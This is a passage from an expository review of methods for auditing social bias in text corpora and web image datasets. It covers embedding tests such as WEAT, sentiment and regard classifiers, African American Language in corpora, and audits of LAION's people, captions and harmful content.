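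This is probably because "nurse" shares contexts with other words associated with women, and the embedding adds their association to that of "nurse" itself. The embedding therefore exaggerates how often the text pairs nurses with women, but the indirect links are relevant if an auditor wants to know what a model could learn from the text as a whole.

Embeddings have a clear advantage over counts when data is sparse. If "matron" appears 15 times and never near "she", its PMI with female terms is undefined or depends on the smoothing constant. An embedding can still place it near "nurse" because both words appear with words such as "ward" and "patient". But a count, unlike a cosine similarity, can be traced to specific passages. An auditor who finds "nurse" in 3,000 windows with female terms can read those windows and discover that some of the female terms refer to patients.

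Counts also have a usable margin of error. Valentini and colleagues tested occupations in Wikipedia and found that most were significantly gendered by the odds ratio. A permutation test on the skip-gram scores, which reshuffled the eight female and eight male terms, identified only two, because such short lists give the test little power. Ethayarajh and colleagues object to significance tests on embeddings altogether, because a permutation test doesn't account for how many co-occurrences each vector is based on.

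For common words, embeddings may not be much more accurate than PMI. The two matched almost exactly in the comparison with American employment figures, although Caliskan-Islam and colleagues mention a pilot study in which raw co-occurrence gave much weaker results than embeddings.

Editing the corpus can partly separate the two kinds of association. Wang, Xue and Greenwald (2019), in *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?*, removed sentences that joined a concept word, such as "flower", to an attribute word, such as "beautiful", and ran WEAT again. Most scores changed significantly, with larger changes for ethnic groups and nations than for flowers or weapons. In English Wikipedia, flowers still scored as more pleasant than insects. The separation is incomplete because a sentence can praise a rose without using the word "flower".

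### Male bias in a shuffled corpus

Embedding scores also depend on how often a word appears, regardless of its context. In a popular pretrained GloVe embedding, Valentini and colleagues found that the roughly 3,000 most frequent words leaned strongly towards men on average, while rarer words leaned towards women. To test whether common words really do appear in more male contexts, they trained new embeddings on the shuffled copies of Wikipedia described in the previous section, which contain no real associations.

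The male lean was still there, and in both skip-gram and GloVe it grew with a word's frequency. It was large for words with more than about 10,000 occurrences. About 12,000 of the 222,000 words in the vocabulary are that frequent, probably including most of those an auditor would want to test. Rare words leaned towards women in GloVe and slightly towards men in skip-gram. The PMI difference had shown no clear trend with frequency.

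Valentini and colleagues attribute the lean to "he" being much more common than "she". Embeddings encode how common a word is as well as what it means, so a frequent word may resemble "he" partly because both are frequent. Wikipedia does have this imbalance, but it is a matter of presence, which an auditor can measure by counting pronouns, and it shouldn't affect a measure of association.

This problem affects some findings more than others. WEAT subtracts one target set from another, so the distortion should largely cancel if both sets are equally common. That is doubtful for names. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues dropped several African American names because they were too rare in the corpus, and the rest may still have been rarer than the European American names. Part of the 1.41 effect size in the table could therefore reflect frequency. Garg and colleagues' occupation scores seem less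 affected, because a general male lean would have pushed the scores of occupations with equal numbers of men and women away from zero, and they found no such shift.

Auditors who train their own embeddings could shuffle the corpus, retrain the embeddings, and use the new word scores as a baseline. This is practical for Wikipedia. On the four-core desktop computer that Valentini and colleagues used, 100 half-hour passes of GloVe would take about two days. A corpus the size of C4 would take far longer, and auditors using someone else's pretrained embedding often don't have the corpus.

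### Steering the result with word choice

Ethayarajh and colleagues show that a tester can get almost any result from WEAT by choosing the words. When they compared "door" with "curtain", "door" was more male with the attribute words "masculine" and "feminine", but more female with "man" and "woman". Both results had the maximum effect size and a p-value of 0.

These extremes follow from the formulas when each target set has only one word. The standard deviation is then always half the difference between the two scores, so d is always 2 or −2, however small the difference. The permutation test has only two arrangements to compare, the original and its reverse, so the published formula can give only a p-value of 0 or 0.5, and a 0 is not evidence of an association. The published WEAT tests are much harder to manipulate because they use several words per set and their word lists come from earlier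 experiments. But anyone who writes new lists for a new group is as free to choose the words as Ethayarajh and colleagues were, and should report how the result changes with different words.

Ethayarajh and colleagues base their claim that WEAT systematically overestimates bias on a second argument. Cosine similarity divides by the length of each vector, and length depends on a word's frequency. Suppose a neutral word's vector has length 2, and its raw overlap (the inner product) with each of "he" and "she" is 2. If the vector for "he" has length 5 and the one for "she" has length 4, the similarities are 0.2 and 0.25, so the neutral word looks more strongly associated with "she". WEAT gives zero for such a word only if the two attribute words are equally common. The proof assumes a lossless compression and one word per set, so it doesn't show how large the error is in a typical test. Ethayarajh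 and colleagues concede that pairs such as "man" and "woman" are often about equally frequent, but they see no reason to expect the same of lists of pleasant and unpleasant words.

### Clusters that survive debiasing

A low score can also mislead. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed measuring a word's gender by its position along the line from "she" to "he", and removing the bias by setting that position to zero for every word that isn't gendered by definition. "Nurse" is then equally close to both pronouns.

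Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much gender bias remained after debiasing. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words in the original embedding and had an algorithm sort all 1,000 into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original gender 99.9% of the time in the original embedding and 92.5% of the time in the debiased one. After debiasing, "nurse" was farther from "she" but still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A second method, which tries to confine gender to a single number in each word's vector during training, did little better, with a match of 85.6%. Gonen and Goldberg also found significant gender associations in both debiased embeddings when they ran WEAT with first names in place of pronouns.

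The treatment removes the direct link to gendered words but barely changes the second-order associations. In an audit, a score of zero along one direction is therefore weak evidence that an embedding is unbiased. A program that screens résumés could still learn to prefer one cluster of words over the other without using any pronouns.

### Searching for biases nobody listed

Embeddings remain valuable for exploration, where a false lead does little harm. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (Swinger, De-Arteaga et al., 2019) presents an algorithm that generates WEAT-style tests automatically. It sorts first names into clusters and common words into categories such as food or occupations, then looks for words in each category that lie unusually close to one cluster of names. The name clusters turned out to follow race, age and gender, and one consisted of Israeli names, a group that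 an American auditor might not have thought to include. Crowd workers confirmed that most of the associations matched stereotypes in society.

Swinger and colleagues also suggest that finding few biases can justify using an embedding, but Gonen and Goldberg's results are evidence against that. The tests are better at detecting possible bias than at ruling it out. An auditor who finds a suspicious association can check it against counts from the corpus.

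### Comparisons across languages and versions

The other reliable use is to compare cases that differ in only one factor. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* ran WEAT on 82 Wikipedia and 75 Common Crawl corpora in different languages, and found stronger gender stereotypes in the languages of richer and more individualistic countries. But the balance of male and female words also varies between languages, so the frequency problem could account for part of the difference.

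Recent text studies tend to combine embeddings with counts. *Sexist textbooks*, an analysis of 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries, counts gendered words that appear in the same sentence as an occupation and also trains embeddings. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) also pairs WEAT with PMI. When the two methods agree, the finding doesn't depend on the quirks of either.

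In 2025 and 2026, much of the interest has moved from corpora to the models themselves. WEAT is then an intrinsic measure, meaning that it measures associations in a model's internal representations. Whether its scores predict how the model treats people on a task has to be tested separately. *I-CARE* (2026) uses the image version of WEAT to check "unlearning", which aims to remove a concept from an image generator. It measures the associations among generated images before and after unlearning and subtracts one from the other. The subtraction cancels any distortion that affects both measurements equally, but not a distortion that unlearning itself changes.

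## Measuring how groups are described in web text

To measure how a group is portrayed, a person or program has to interpret what the text says about its members. Counting words that appear together is not enough, because "nurse" could appear near "she" equally often in a corpus where female nurses spot mistakes that doctors miss and in one where they flirt with patients.

### Sentiment, regard, topic and voice

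The simplest aspect of portrayal to measure is sentiment, the overall tone of a text, from negative to positive. Regard is the social standing that the text gives to a particular person or group. Topic is the subject being discussed when the group appears, such as sport or illness. Authenticity of voice is whether text in a group's dialect was written by people who speak it or by someone imitating them.

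Sentiment and regard often agree, but a description can be sad but respectful, or cheerful but demeaning. The first two example sentences below are invented. The other two come from *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019). That paper introduced regard as a measure of bias and used "XYZ" as a placeholder for any group.

| Sentence | Sentiment | Regard for the subject |
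|---|---|---|
| Hundreds wept at the funeral of the Muslim doctor who had saved their children. | Negative | Positive |
| We had a wonderful time laughing at the deaf waiter. | Positive | Negative |
| XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone. | Negative | Positive |
| XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy. | Positive | Negative |

Sheng and colleagues tested how often sentiment and regard diverge by having language models complete phrases about people of different genders, races and sexual orientations. They replaced the group's name with "XYZ" so that it couldn't influence the annotators, and three people rated each of 360 sentences on both measures. The correlation between the ratings was 0.95 for phrases such as "XYZ was known for", which tend to produce explicit praise or blame. It was 0.70 for phrases about jobs, such as "XYZ worked as", because people look down on some occupations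 even when they are described neutrally.

Automatic sentiment scores were a poorer substitute for human ratings of regard. Scores from VADER, a widely used program that rates text with a word list and rules, had a correlation of only 0.54 with the human ratings for the sentences about jobs. An audit that relies on such scores can therefore miss much of the difference in how a corpus describes two groups. Researchers still often report both sentiment and regard, as in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026).

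### Early audits of sentiment

The first section described a comparison of the sentiment around "Jewish" and "Arab" in C4. Dodge and colleagues made it by combining several existing lists of positive and negative words and counting every listed word in the same paragraph as either term. They found 3.4 million such words near "Jewish" and 1.2 million near "Arab", so the gap of 7.5 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. But like other co-occurrence counts, this one doesn't record whom each word describes. A sympathetic report about an Arab family whose home was bombed adds negative words to the total for "Arab", just as an insult does. The gap is therefore good evidence that "Arab" appears in grimmer paragraphs, but weaker evidence that C4 disparages Arabs.

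Elazar and colleagues averaged the sentiment of whole sentences containing terms for gender, religion or race in nine corpora. Most averages were neutral or slightly positive, but sentences with "black" in phrases such as "black woman" were more negative in every corpus. An earlier study of the Pile, one of the nine, had found slightly negative sentiment for most terms. Elazar and colleagues attribute the difference to method, because the earlier study scored only the words that most often appeared with each term. The sign of an average therefore means little, and auditors should compare groups only when they have used the same method for each.

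Even the comparison between groups may be unreliable here. The nine corpora include scientific papers, news articles and image captions, and it would be odd if text about Black people were more negative in tone in all of them. There is evidence of a flaw in the scoring program that could produce the same pattern.

### Programs that score the group's name

Elazar and colleagues used a version of TextBlob, a free program that looks up words in a list and averages their scores. In *Counting Feeling*, Moro traced the scores to a list of 2,918 words, many of which its creators had rated by hand. On a scale from −1 to 1, TextBlob gives "I love those who hate me" and "I hate those who love me" the same score, −0.15.

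In Scholars' Lab's *Poems with Pattern and VADER, Part 1*, Ethan Reed used TextBlob to score the sentiment of 26 books of poetry from the Black Arts Movement. Quincy Troupe's "Come Sing a Song", which Reed reads as a celebration, got the most negative score of any poem. Reed found that TextBlob's word list has three senses of "black", with scores of 0 for the racial group, −0.4 for "extremely dark" and −0.1 for the colour. TextBlob doesn't distinguish between these senses in a text, so it uses their average, −0.167. "I am a black woman" therefore gets a negative score, although nothing in it is negative.

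In a longer sentence, the other words reduce this penalty. Suppose a sentence has three other words on the list, with an average score of 0.2. If the group's name isn't on the list, the sentence scores 0.2. If the name is "black", the score falls to (0.6 − 0.167) ÷ 4, or about 0.11. The word's own score could therefore explain part, and possibly all, of the difference that Elazar and colleagues found.

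Programs that learn from examples can have a similar fault. If a toxicity classifier's training comments mention a group mostly in insults, it may learn to treat the group's name as a sign of abuse. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) gave six programs pairs of sentences that should receive similar scores. The sentences in each pair below differ in either the group named or the dialect.

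| Program | "You're white" | "You're black" | "I can't forget you" | "Cant fuhgit you" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective (toxicity, 0 to 1) | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Detoxify (toxicity, 0 to 1) | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| Detoxify Unbiased (toxicity, 0 to 1) | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| TextBlob (sentiment, −1 to 1) | 0 | −0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Flair (sentiment, −1 to 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
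| VADER (sentiment) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The largest gap between "white" and "black" came from the version of Detoxify whose name suggests it is less biased. VADER showed no gap, but it scored every test sentence zero, probably because its word list contains none of the words that give the sentences their tone, so this result is weak evidence about its fairness. A few sentences can't establish how a program behaves in general, but Resende and colleagues also examined tweets, YouTube reviews and recorded interviews. They found that most of the programs gave worse scores to text with more African American English expressions, even after accounting for grammar and vocabulary.

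### The swap test

An auditor can check for this fault before using a program on a corpus:

1. Write sentences in which the group should make no difference to the score, such as "My ___ neighbour bought a bicycle".
2. Fill the blank with each group's name in turn and score every version.
3. Average the scores for each group and compare them. The sentences are otherwise identical, so any difference comes from the name.

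Suppose the average score for "Black" is 0.1 below that for "white" in the swap test, and real sentences from a corpus show the same gap. The corpus result is then no evidence that the text portrays Black people more negatively. To remove the effect of the group's name, researchers can replace it with a neutral placeholder in the corpus sentences and score them again, much as Sheng and colleagues hid the groups from their annotators. This is better than subtracting 0.1 from every corpus result, because the size of the effect depends on the rest of the sentence, as the TextBlob example shows.

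Swapping a group term can change a sentence's meaning. For example, a different score may be justified when "white" becomes "Black" in "The white officer apologised for his racist remark". A person has to check that each swapped sentence still makes sense and means much the same. Swapping names also can't detect bias against a dialect. Detecting that bias requires pairs of sentences with the same meaning in two dialects.

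### Regard in Common Crawl

*Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, by Udagawa and colleagues, measured regard in Common Crawl in a four-step audit.

1. The team sampled more than 3 million English documents and kept sentences of moderate length.
2. They searched for their 97 keywords, which cover ten classes such as nationality, religion, disability and diet, but not age.
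3. A small language model, trained on the Mixtral judgments described earlier, removed false matches such as "female fireflies" and a photographer whose first name is Christian.
4. A second small model, also trained on Mixtral's answers, labelled the regard for each person or group as positive, neutral or negative. The analysis used up to 100,000 sentences per keyword.

The model in the third step agreed with Mixtral at a kappa of about 0.59. For a few keywords, the team also compared human annotators with each other and with the models, and found kappas of 0.56 to 0.70. The regard classifier had an F1 score of 0.91, or 0.82 when rare categories count as much as common ones. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and its maximum is 1. But the labels treated as correct in this test came from two versions of Mixtral, so the score measures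 how well the classifier matches Mixtral. If Mixtral rates some groups unfairly, the classifier will too, and the F1 score won't show it.

Of the seven racial and ethnic terms, "white" had the largest share of sentences with negative regard, over 20%. This probably reflects marking, meaning that writers seldom call someone white unless race matters to the story. For example, the classifier gave a negative label to a sentence about three white males who made racist comments while assaulting a man. Both the sentence and its label are reasonable. The figure therefore reflects when people write "white", and is not an estimate of how people on the web regard white people.

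To find the words behind these labels, Udagawa and colleagues calculated two ratios for each word and used the smaller one as its score. The first is the word's frequency in sentences about one group divided by its average frequency across the groups in that class. The second starts with the sentences about the group that contain the word, and divides the share with a given regard label by one third, the average share for the three labels. If "supremacist" were five times as common as average in sentences about white people, and 80% of the sentences containing it were negative, the ratios would be 5 and 0.8 ÷ 0.333, or 2.4, so the score would be 2.4. A word therefore ranks high only if it is both distinctive of the group and usually accompanied by that kind of regard.

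| Group | Words that rank high with positive regard | Words that rank high with negative regard |
|---|---|---|
| Arab | generosity, hospitality, poets | terrorist, assaults, bomb |
| Black | uplifting, Pulitzer, congresswoman | fatally, cops, shot |
| White | teammates, educated, loving | supremacist, racists, mob |
| Chinese | scientists, innovation, ambitious | theft, spreading, racist |
| Iraqi | sacrifice, brave, courage | executed, prison, suicide |
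| Mexican | guitar, painter, vibrant | drug, illegal, deportation |
| Pakistani | pioneer, Nobel, brave | terrorist, fake, banned |
| Ukrainian | courage, dignity, resilience | conspiracy, corruption, imprisonment |

Frequency alone gave a much less useful list. For "Arab", it produced mostly related names, such as "Palestinian" and "Lebanon". The team also compared their results for nationalities with SeeGULL, a collection of known stereotypes. The top 500 words under the combined score included 47% of SeeGULL's negative stereotypes, compared with 25% for frequency alone.

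The negative words for Black people suggest that the classifier confuses regard with sentiment. "Fatally", "cops" and "shot" seem to come from reports of police killings, and "unarmed" is among the words most distinctive of "Black" overall. A report that police shot an unarmed Black man has negative sentiment, but it doesn't lower his standing. Some of the sentences containing these words may describe suspects, and a negative label would then fit the team's definition of regard. Hand-labelling a few hundred of the sentences would show how many concern victims.

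Udagawa and colleagues also tested a remedy in which they deleted sentences until no more than 1% of those about any group had negative regard. The rate of "terrorist" in sentences about Arabs fell to 46% of its original level, and that of "supremacist" in sentences about white people fell to 19%. They did not train a language model on the altered text to see whether its behaviour improved. The remedy deletes accurate reports of racist attacks as well as slurs.

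### Topics linked to old age

The regard audit did not cover age, but Díaz and colleagues examined it in C4. They found about 110,000 occurrences of terms for old age in its 365 million documents. The words most associated with these terms included "dementia" and "degeneration". A topic classifier also linked the terms to medical conditions, assisted living, and products for the skin and face, probably from advertising for anti-ageing creams.

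This finding is about topic and doesn't establish that the text is disrespectful. A guide for families of people with dementia may describe those people with great care. The problem is the narrow range of roles, since text in C4 that mentions old age is disproportionately about decline or how to hide it.

Díaz and colleagues point out that deleting the offending pages would be easy but would make older people even scarcer in the data. They suggest collecting or generating other text about older people, ideally with experiments on how the additions affect a model. If that isn't feasible, developers can at least test the finished model for the same skew and warn users about it.

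### Authentic and imitated African American Language

Sentiment, regard and topic all concern the people a text describes, whereas Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied the people who write it. In *Data Caricatures*, they examined African American Language (AAL), which other researchers call African American English, in 12 open corpora. Many but not all African Americans use AAL, as do some other people. It has its own grammar, in which "He be driving" means that he drives habitually.

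The team used a classifier trained on tweets and census data to estimate how likely each document was to be in AAL. They then counted the documents for which AAL was the most likely of the classifier's four language varieties.

| Corpus | Documents classified as AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 0.03% |
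| DCLM-Baseline (sample) | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

FineWeb-Edu keeps only educational text, so Deas and colleagues included it as a baseline. They conclude that AAL is underrepresented in every corpus compared with the American population. This is very likely true, but population share is an awkward comparison because many AAL speakers write websites and reports in mainstream English. Filtering, including the word blocklist used for C4, also causes some of the shortage.

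Even these small shares are probably too high. Three native AAL speakers with training in linguistics or language technology read a sample of texts that the classifier had rated at least 50% likely to be AAL. They found AAL features in 45% of the texts it rated 50% to 60% likely, but in only 23% of those it rated over 90% likely. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms or artists' names, such as Lil Wayne, and one was in Hawaiian Creole. After weighting by the number of C4 documents at each likelihood level, about 42% of the texts were real matches. If that held for all the C4 documents classified as AAL, the true share would be nearer 0.03%, plus whatever the classifier missed. As in the earlier example of a rare group, false matches outnumber real ones even though the classifier wrongly flags only about 4 in 10,000 of the other documents.

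The annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts that did contain AAL features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Of these, 70% did not seem to have been written by a human at all. Others came from company social media accounts borrowing the style ("Ball out by clicking the link below") or from forum users who exaggerated it. The 51% probably includes some authentic texts, because in an earlier study by several of the same researchers, annotators judged 21% of texts that people had written in AAL to be unnatural or machine-made. Even so, the share in C4 is more than twice as high.

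Song lyrics also distort how web text represents AAL. About 12% of the C4 documents classified as AAL shared a sequence of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics, and the true figure is probably higher because no collection of lyrics is complete. Lyrics can be authentic, but they are written for performance, so a model that learned AAL mainly from them would poorly capture how AAL speakers ask about a prescription or a tax form.

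The annotators also judged 28.9% of the C4 texts with AAL features inappropriate for a language model to generate, and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes. These two figures are much less reliable than the one for native speakers. The annotators agreed fairly well on whether a native speaker wrote a text (kappa 0.62), but much less on appropriateness (0.19), and no better than chance on stereotyping (−0.02). Each pair of annotators both answered the stereotyping question for only about 14 texts, so that kappa is imprecise. The team gave no detailed definition of a stereotype because they wanted personal views. The 24.5% is an average of three people's opinions, and three other AAL speakers might have given a very different figure.

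### Other languages

Audits in other languages can't just translate the English categories. The survey *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025) found that about 87% of multilingual bias studies covered sexism, while many other kinds of bias received little attention. Caste matters greatly in India but never appears in English bias datasets. Studies of Chinese may need to cover household registration (a person's official place of residence), and studies of Korean may need to cover family structure.

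*BhashaKritika* (2025) describes using language models to generate training text for Indian languages because web text was scarce. In the Hindi textbook-style passages, the words for "extremist" and "fundamentalist" were more strongly associated with Islam, and those for "spiritual" and "holy" with Hinduism. But "aggressive" leaned slightly towards Hinduism and "tolerant" slightly towards Islam. An attempt to reduce the bias barely changed the strongest negative associations, with the score for "extremist" falling from 0.131 to 0.130. These association scores don't show whether the passages call Muslims extremists or discuss the accusation. They do show that developers who replace web text with generated text still need to audit it.

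*IndoBias* (2026) compared sources of Indonesian text indirectly, by training models on each source and testing the models for stereotypes. The model trained on CC-100, a collection of Common Crawl web text, scored 0.585 for bias, compared with 0.555 for Wikipedia and 0.546 for news. *IndoBias* attributes the difference to the lack of filtering in the web text. This is plausible, but the scores only measure bias in the models. Confirming the explanation would require measuring how the three sources portray the groups in the test.

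## Audits of web image datasets

Early audits of web image datasets looked for harmful material rather than counting people. Researchers had no affordable way to label hundreds of millions of pictures, so they searched by keyword and read captions. Automatic classifiers have since let them estimate who appears in LAION-400M and LAION-5B, and what appears alongside those people.

### Pornography behind ordinary searches

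LAION-400M came out in 2021 with a public search page. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, reported that searches there for everyday words such as "Aunty", "Nigerian", "Latina" and "big" returned pornography, including scenes of rape.

The page used CLIP to choose its results, so CLIP rather than the dataset could have caused them. To check, the team searched the captions directly for three words, including "Desi", which refers to people of South Asian origin. They counted the matches that also had a term such as "porn", "sex" or "hot" in the caption or web address, and noted how many of those images LAION had tagged "NSFW" ("not safe for work").

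| Word in the caption | Matches | With a listed sexual term | With a sexual term and LAION's "NSFW" tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 34.1% | 0.5% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28.2% | 2.4% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16.4% | 1.6% |

LAION had estimated that such images made up less than 1% of the whole dataset. Birhane and colleagues conclude that LAION's CLIP-generated tags are unreliable. That is likely, but their own word list may be too broad, because a plain text search for "hot" can also match "photo". The evidence is strongest for "Latina", where both methods give a rate well above 1%. For "Desi", the result depends entirely on the word list.

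### Hateful captions in a larger dataset

*Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a dataset's size makes up for bad data, as some developers had hoped. The team sampled 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B. The program pysentimiento estimated how likely each caption was to be hateful, aggressive or aimed at particular people, and the team counted a caption if any of the three probabilities was over 50%.

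The share rose from 0.298% in the smaller dataset to 0.344% in the larger one, an increase of about 15%. The paper's headline figure of 12% is more cautious because it is the increase from the top of the first confidence interval to the bottom of the second. A rate of 0.344% amounts to about 8 million captions in the English part of LAION-5B.

The samples are so large that chance is unlikely to explain the rise, but the dataset's size may not be the cause either. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that LAION used a lower CLIP threshold for the larger dataset, which let in captions that matched their images less closely. Each entry lists its similarity score, so a researcher could apply the old threshold to the new data and check whether the difference remains.

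The absolute rates are less certain than the comparison between the two datasets. If pysentimiento wrongly flagged only 2 in 1,000 harmless captions, those mistakes would make up most of the flagged captions in both datasets. One caption that it rated 90% likely to be hateful was a partisan headline about taxes and illegal immigrants, which some readers would call hostile but not hateful.

The team also found that LAION's filter for explicit images missed some of the abusive text. About 6% of the images that the filter rated unsafe had captions that pysentimiento rated hateful, as did 0.24% of the images that the filter rated safe. Some violent sexual captions about women accompanied inoffensive pictures.

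### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material. LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December and said this was temporary (LAION, 2023).

LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It compared codes computed from the images with lists kept by child-protection organisations, so nobody had to open a picture to find a match (LAION, 2024). It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Thiel had identified as live. Many of the others were probably dead. LAION also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported for exposing children's private information.

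The new dataset has about 5.5 billion pairs and comes in two versions. The "research" version leaves out images that a classifier rated almost certainly unsafe and whose text also looked suspicious, about 1.1% of the original. The "research-safe" version leaves out about 3%, including most of the explicit images. Researchers who start an audit today therefore examine data slightly different from what Stable Diffusion was trained on.

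### The people in LAION-400M

Girrbach and colleagues ran their classifiers on about 200 million boxes, each drawn around a person in LAION-400M. About 42% of the boxes show men, 35% show women, and the rest show both or give no clear sign of gender. Men make up about 55% of the boxes with a clear gender, so women are moderately underrepresented relative to an equal split.

For race/ethnicity, the classifier labelled more than half of the boxes "unclear" and about 28% White, roughly four times the share labelled Black, the next largest group. White people make up at least 56% of the boxes not labelled "unclear". That is close to the non-Hispanic White share of the American population but far above any estimate of the White share of the world population, so the size of the skew depends heavily on the population used for comparison.

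The team also counted captions that name a country or its people. Among images that show a person, the United States has 603,000 and India has 602,000. France has 469,000, about 16 times as many as India relative to population. Countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia also have few images for their populations. Americans writing for other Americans seldom mention their country, so this count probably understates the American share.

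### Crime words in captions

Girrbach and colleagues then collected the images whose captions contain any of 63 crime words, such as "thief", "fraud" and "terrorist". They dropped images with unclear or mixed labels and compared each group's share of the remaining images with its share of the whole dataset.

| Perceived group | Change in share beside crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
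| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

The share of people who look Middle Eastern roughly triples, but from a very low base. White people probably remain the largest group in these images, because a 22% relative fall from 56% leaves them with about 44%. If men make up a little over half of the images that show only one gender, a 57% relative increase takes their share above 80%.

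Some of the 63 words are ambiguous. "Battery" also appears in captions for phones, and "assassin" in captions for a series of video games. But the result for men does not depend on a few such words. Of the 59 words with at least 100 captions, only "felony" did not lean towards men. A similar breakdown by race would help show whether "terrorist" accounts for most of the Middle Eastern figure.

### News, photo agencies or stereotype

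A person pictured with a crime word in the caption may be a victim, a judge, an actor or a minister promising to fight corruption, rather than a criminal. The figures for men are partly explained by men committing most recorded crime. The figures for race are harder to interpret, and news coverage alone could make them large.

LAION-400M includes advertisements and product photographs as well as news. Captions with crime words come largely from news sites, so a group that appears rarely in advertisements but often in the news will look linked to crime. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the people in the whole dataset but 6% of those in news pictures. If every crime caption came from the news, and the group were no more common in crime pictures than in other news pictures, its share would still be 200% higher in crime pictures than in the whole dataset, which is almost the entire increase measured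 for Middle Eastern people.

An auditor could test this by repeating the count with other news words, such as "minister", "election" or "flood". If the Middle Eastern share also triples beside those words, the association is with being in the news. If it rises much less, crime itself accounts for the difference.

Photo agencies could inflate the numbers further by selling one picture of an arrest to hundreds of websites, which may each reuse the caption. Birhane and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly 30% of the pairs in the English part of LAION-5B are duplicates. LAION removed some duplicates, but copies on different sites can remain in the dataset.

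The agencies' own sites supply only a small part of such data. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) built a newer image dataset partly from LAION and blocked a list of domains that included Getty and Shutterstock. This removed about 2% of the images remaining at that stage. The agencies' true contribution is larger, because newspapers usually use their own servers to host the pictures they buy.

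Stock agencies also sell staged scenes, in which a photographer chooses a model to play a burglar or a hacker. Those pictures are the most direct evidence of stereotyping, since no real event limited the photographer's choice. But a skew that comes from the news can still reflect prejudice, because editors choose which suspects to picture and which countries to cover only during a war.

Classifier error is another possible explanation. Girrbach and colleagues collected their training examples of Middle Eastern people by searching captions for country names. If many of those pictures showed soldiers or ruined streets, the classifier may have learned to treat these as signs that someone is Middle Eastern. It would then overcount the group in images where crime words are common. The human check of the labels was not designed to detect this.

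News coverage of war and terrorism probably explains much of the Middle Eastern figure, though nobody has measured how much. A model learns from the same image-text pairs whatever the cause, but the cause affects which remedy would work. Removing duplicates would help if news agencies are responsible, while adding ordinary pictures would help if there are too few of them.

### Pleasant and hateful captions

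Girrbach and colleagues also scored the tone of the captions with VADER, the word-list program described earlier, and left out those it rated neutral. For images of men, 33% of the remaining captions were negative, compared with 21% for women. The share was highest for people who looked Middle Eastern, at 40%. The difference between women and men also appeared when they used a trained sentiment classifier.

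On these numbers, LAION-400M seems to describe women more favorably, but images of women also scored higher at every threshold when the team ran the hate-speech program that Birhane and colleagues had used. Many of the high-scoring captions were pornographic. The program was built to detect hatred of women and immigrants, which may exaggerate the gap. The two results are compatible because a pornographic caption can demean a woman while calling her "beautiful", which raises its sentiment score.

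### Finding topics with a sparse autoencoder

Measuring crime words and sentiment tests only for links that researchers thought to look for. To search more widely, Girrbach and colleagues had a multimodal model describe each of the 200 million people in a few sentences. They converted the descriptions into embeddings and used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to find recurring themes. The autoencoder processes each embedding in three steps.

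1. It expands the embedding into a list of numbers 16 to 64 times as long.
2. It keeps a small set of the largest numbers, typically 20 or 32, and sets the rest to zero.
3. It reconstructs the original embedding from the numbers that remain. Training adjusts the network until the reconstruction is close.

Because so few numbers can be active at once, each position in the long list tends to come to represent one recurring theme, such as ball sports. To name a theme, the researchers compared it with 2,392 topic labels from Google and a news-industry body, and kept the five closest. They then calculated how often each group and topic occur together:

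P(group, topic) = sum over all themes of P(theme) × P(group | theme) × P(topic | theme)

Suppose one theme is active in 1% of descriptions, Black men account for 40% of those, and "basketball" has a weight of 0.3 among the theme's labels. The theme adds 0.01 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.0012, to the total for Black men and basketball. If Black men made up 5% of everyone and had no link to the theme, the theme would add only 0.00015. PMI compares the two totals summed over all themes. The researchers averaged the results of 24 autoencoders so that the findings would not depend on one training run.

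| Perceived group | Topics linked to men | Topics linked to women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Basketball, football, assault and injury | Gymnastics, poverty and hunger, skin and beauty |
| East Asian | Comics, video games, martial arts | Comics, Chinese culture, school and languages |
| Latino | Bull and horse riding, luxury cars, soccer | Motorcycling, nutrition, women's rights |
| Middle Eastern | Islam, weapons, the military | Islam, data protection, archaeology |
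| South Asian | Cricket, Indian religions, Bollywood | Indian religions, traditional music, Bollywood |
| Southeast Asian | Buddhism, martial arts, work and labour | Fruit and vegetables, markets, natural medicine |
| White | Men's health, ice hockey, ageing | Beauty pageants, pregnancy, flowers |

These topics are the most distinctive of each group, not necessarily the most common. Girrbach and colleagues point out that White people are linked to general subjects such as health and ageing, as if they were the default people, while other groups are linked to a region or a religion. The weapons and military topics also fit the idea that many pictures of Middle Eastern men come from war reporting.

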